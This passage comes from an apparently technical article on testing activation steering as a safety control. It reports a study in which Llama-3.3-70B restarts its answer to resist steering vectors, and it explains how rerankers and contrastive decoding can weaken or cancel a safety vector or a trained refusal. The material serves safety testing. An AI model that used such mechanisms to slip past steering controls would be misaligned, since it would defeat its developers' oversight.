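The samples also need to cover many prompts. Drawing 1,000 answers to each of 19 prompts would give little evidence about other prompts. If each sample uses a newly drawn prompt, the result applies to the average request, but it may hide a rare prompt on which the control nearly always fails. High-risk prompts therefore each need repeated samples.

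At these rates, errors by an automatic judge also matter. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would produce about 190 false alarms in 19,000 samples, and someone would have to check them. If the judge detects only 90% of real failures, the required number of samples rises to about 21,000.

### When the model corrects itself

The model itself can also resist steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes drifts off topic under steering, then detects the problem in its text and starts again while the steering vector is still on.

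In one example, the model was asked how to calculate a probability while being steered with a vector for human body positions. It began by talking about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability. The second attempt scored 75 out of 100, up from zero for the first, although it still included an irrelevant law from optics.

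The experiment used 38 everyday requests, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, and unrelated features from sparse autoencoders. The team added a feature's direction at every generated token and chose each steering strength so that first attempts would average about 30 points out of 100. A language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly wrote that it was starting over, and scored each attempt.

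Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and the last attempt was better than the first in 3.8%. The four smaller models, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, improved after a restart in fewer than 1% of responses. No restart occurred in 7,892 responses without steering. Vectors made from Wikipedia articles gave a similar improvement rate of 3.6% in the large model, so the effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders. Improvement was most common at moderate steering strengths. Weak steering left little to correct, and strong steering made the text too incoherent to recover.

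### Why it restarts

Off-topic text alone can trigger a restart, so a restart does not show that the model has detected the vector inside its own activations. The team gave an unsteered model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of an off-topic steered answer and let it continue. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same prompts. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, while only about half of the steered model's did. The vector therefore makes recovery harder, even though it causes the text that triggers the restart.

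It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself, because the steering vector is still active. McKenzie and colleagues scored the relevance of steered text in 447 episodes of successful self-correction. Steered continuations scored 8.7 with no helpful text before them and 30.4 after an on-topic passage of the same length as the correction. The model's own corrected text scored 54.5. They conclude that earlier on-topic text explains about half of the improvement, and that something else also helps keep the text on topic. But they selected these episodes because the correction had succeeded, which favours the corrected text, so the unexplained half may be smaller.

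They also looked for features involved in restarting. Ablating a set of 26 lowered the rate of successful self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%, while ablating equally active random features gave a rate of 4.2%. On 20 new requests, ablating the same set lowered the rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of only about three responses. The features seem to contribute to self-correction, although most of it continues without them.

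Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised successful self-correction from 3.8% to 14.8%. Many system prompts include an instruction to stay on topic, which is one reason to test with the system prompt that users will meet. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

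The team's sampling procedure included a repetition penalty of 1.1, which may have contributed. The penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. In the usual form, it divides a logit of 20 by 1.1, which makes that token about six times less likely relative to a new one. Steered text tends to repeat words from the steered topic, so the penalty may have helped the model to leave that topic. The unsteered runs can't rule this out because they had no off-topic words to penalise. Running the steered model with and without the penalty would show whether it had this effect.

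It is unclear whether models resist safety vectors in the same way. The study left out abstract features, such as one for politely rejecting a request, because models have trouble recognising that kind of steering as abnormal. A refusal also looks like a sensible answer, unlike a paragraph on body positions in an explanation of probability. Both points suggest that a refusal vector would trigger fewer restarts. However, the study measured only explicit restarts, and a model might also return to its usual behaviour without announcing it.

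### Telling self-correction from cancellation

If a product shows only the corrected part of an answer, self-correction looks much like silent cancellation. The crossed test distinguishes the two because self-correction also happens in plain sampling, without any added procedure.

| Cause | Vector's effect in plain sampling | Vector's effect in the full procedure | Complete text |
|---|---|---|---|
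| Cancellation between passes | Strong | Weak | Looks unsteered from the first word |
| Self-correction | Lost in some answers | Lost in some answers | Starts off steered, then restarts |
| Feeble vector | Weak | Weak | Looks unsteered from the first word |

Testers need the complete text, including discarded candidates and any hidden reasoning, because an extractor that keeps only the final answer would delete the evidence of a restart. Reasoning models often correct themselves without steering, so the useful measure for them is how many more restarts occur with steering than without it.

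The size of the loss also suggests that self-correction isn't the main cause. At the rates measured so far, self-correction could weaken a control slightly but couldn't reduce a 76-point effect to 2 points.

Reranking can make a rare self-correction common, though. Suppose a model overcomes a safety vector in 3.8% of its answers, and a reranker always ranks those answers first. With 16 candidates per request, the reranker would select such an answer in 46% of requests. In the crossed test, the vector's effect would then be strong with one sample and much weaker with 16, which could look like a fault in the reranker alone. Counting self-corrections among all the candidates would show that the model and the reranker together weakened the effect.

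### Cost and simpler alternatives

A small language model can generate the samples quickly. If 19,000 answers average 300 tokens, generating all 5.7 million tokens would take less than 11 minutes at the 8,991 tokens per second that EasySteer reached on short outputs. Large models are much slower. Generating 19,000 images would take about 55 hours at the 10.3 seconds per image that Xiang and colleagues measured for their safety method. Checking the outputs will often take longer than generating them.

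A developer can avoid some of this work for guidance and contrastive decoding by first calculating whether the vector's effect will largely cancel. This calculation uses the weights and the logits of each pass, and needs no more than a few hundred prompts. A developer can also simplify the procedure for requests where safety matters most, for example by drawing one sample and using a fresh cache. This makes those answers slower or less accurate, but removes the faults that the test is meant to find.

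Training the behaviour into the model avoids faults such as steering the wrong pass or reusing an unsteered cache. In the comparison by Guan and colleagues, preference training also reduced jailbreaks much more than steering did. A trained model still needs an end-to-end test, because a change to the weights affects every pass that uses them, and a decoder that subtracts one pass from another can cancel a trained refusal in the same way as a steered one.

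A classifier that checks the final answer is probably the strongest alternative when people can recognise the failure by reading the answer. It runs after guidance, reranking and voting, so they can't undo its effect. If it catches nine in ten unwanted answers, regardless of which ones the reranker picks, the failure rate before the check can be 10% instead of 1%. Testing steering with best-of-64 then takes about 1,800 samples instead of about 19,000, plus a separate test of the classifier.

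A classifier offers less protection against failures that are hard to see in the text, such as a plausible lie, so steering can help more. A four-way test with 1,600 answers is then small enough to repeat whenever the settings change. The larger sample is worth collecting mainly when the product draws many candidates and the developer can't show that the reranker rejects the unwanted behaviour.
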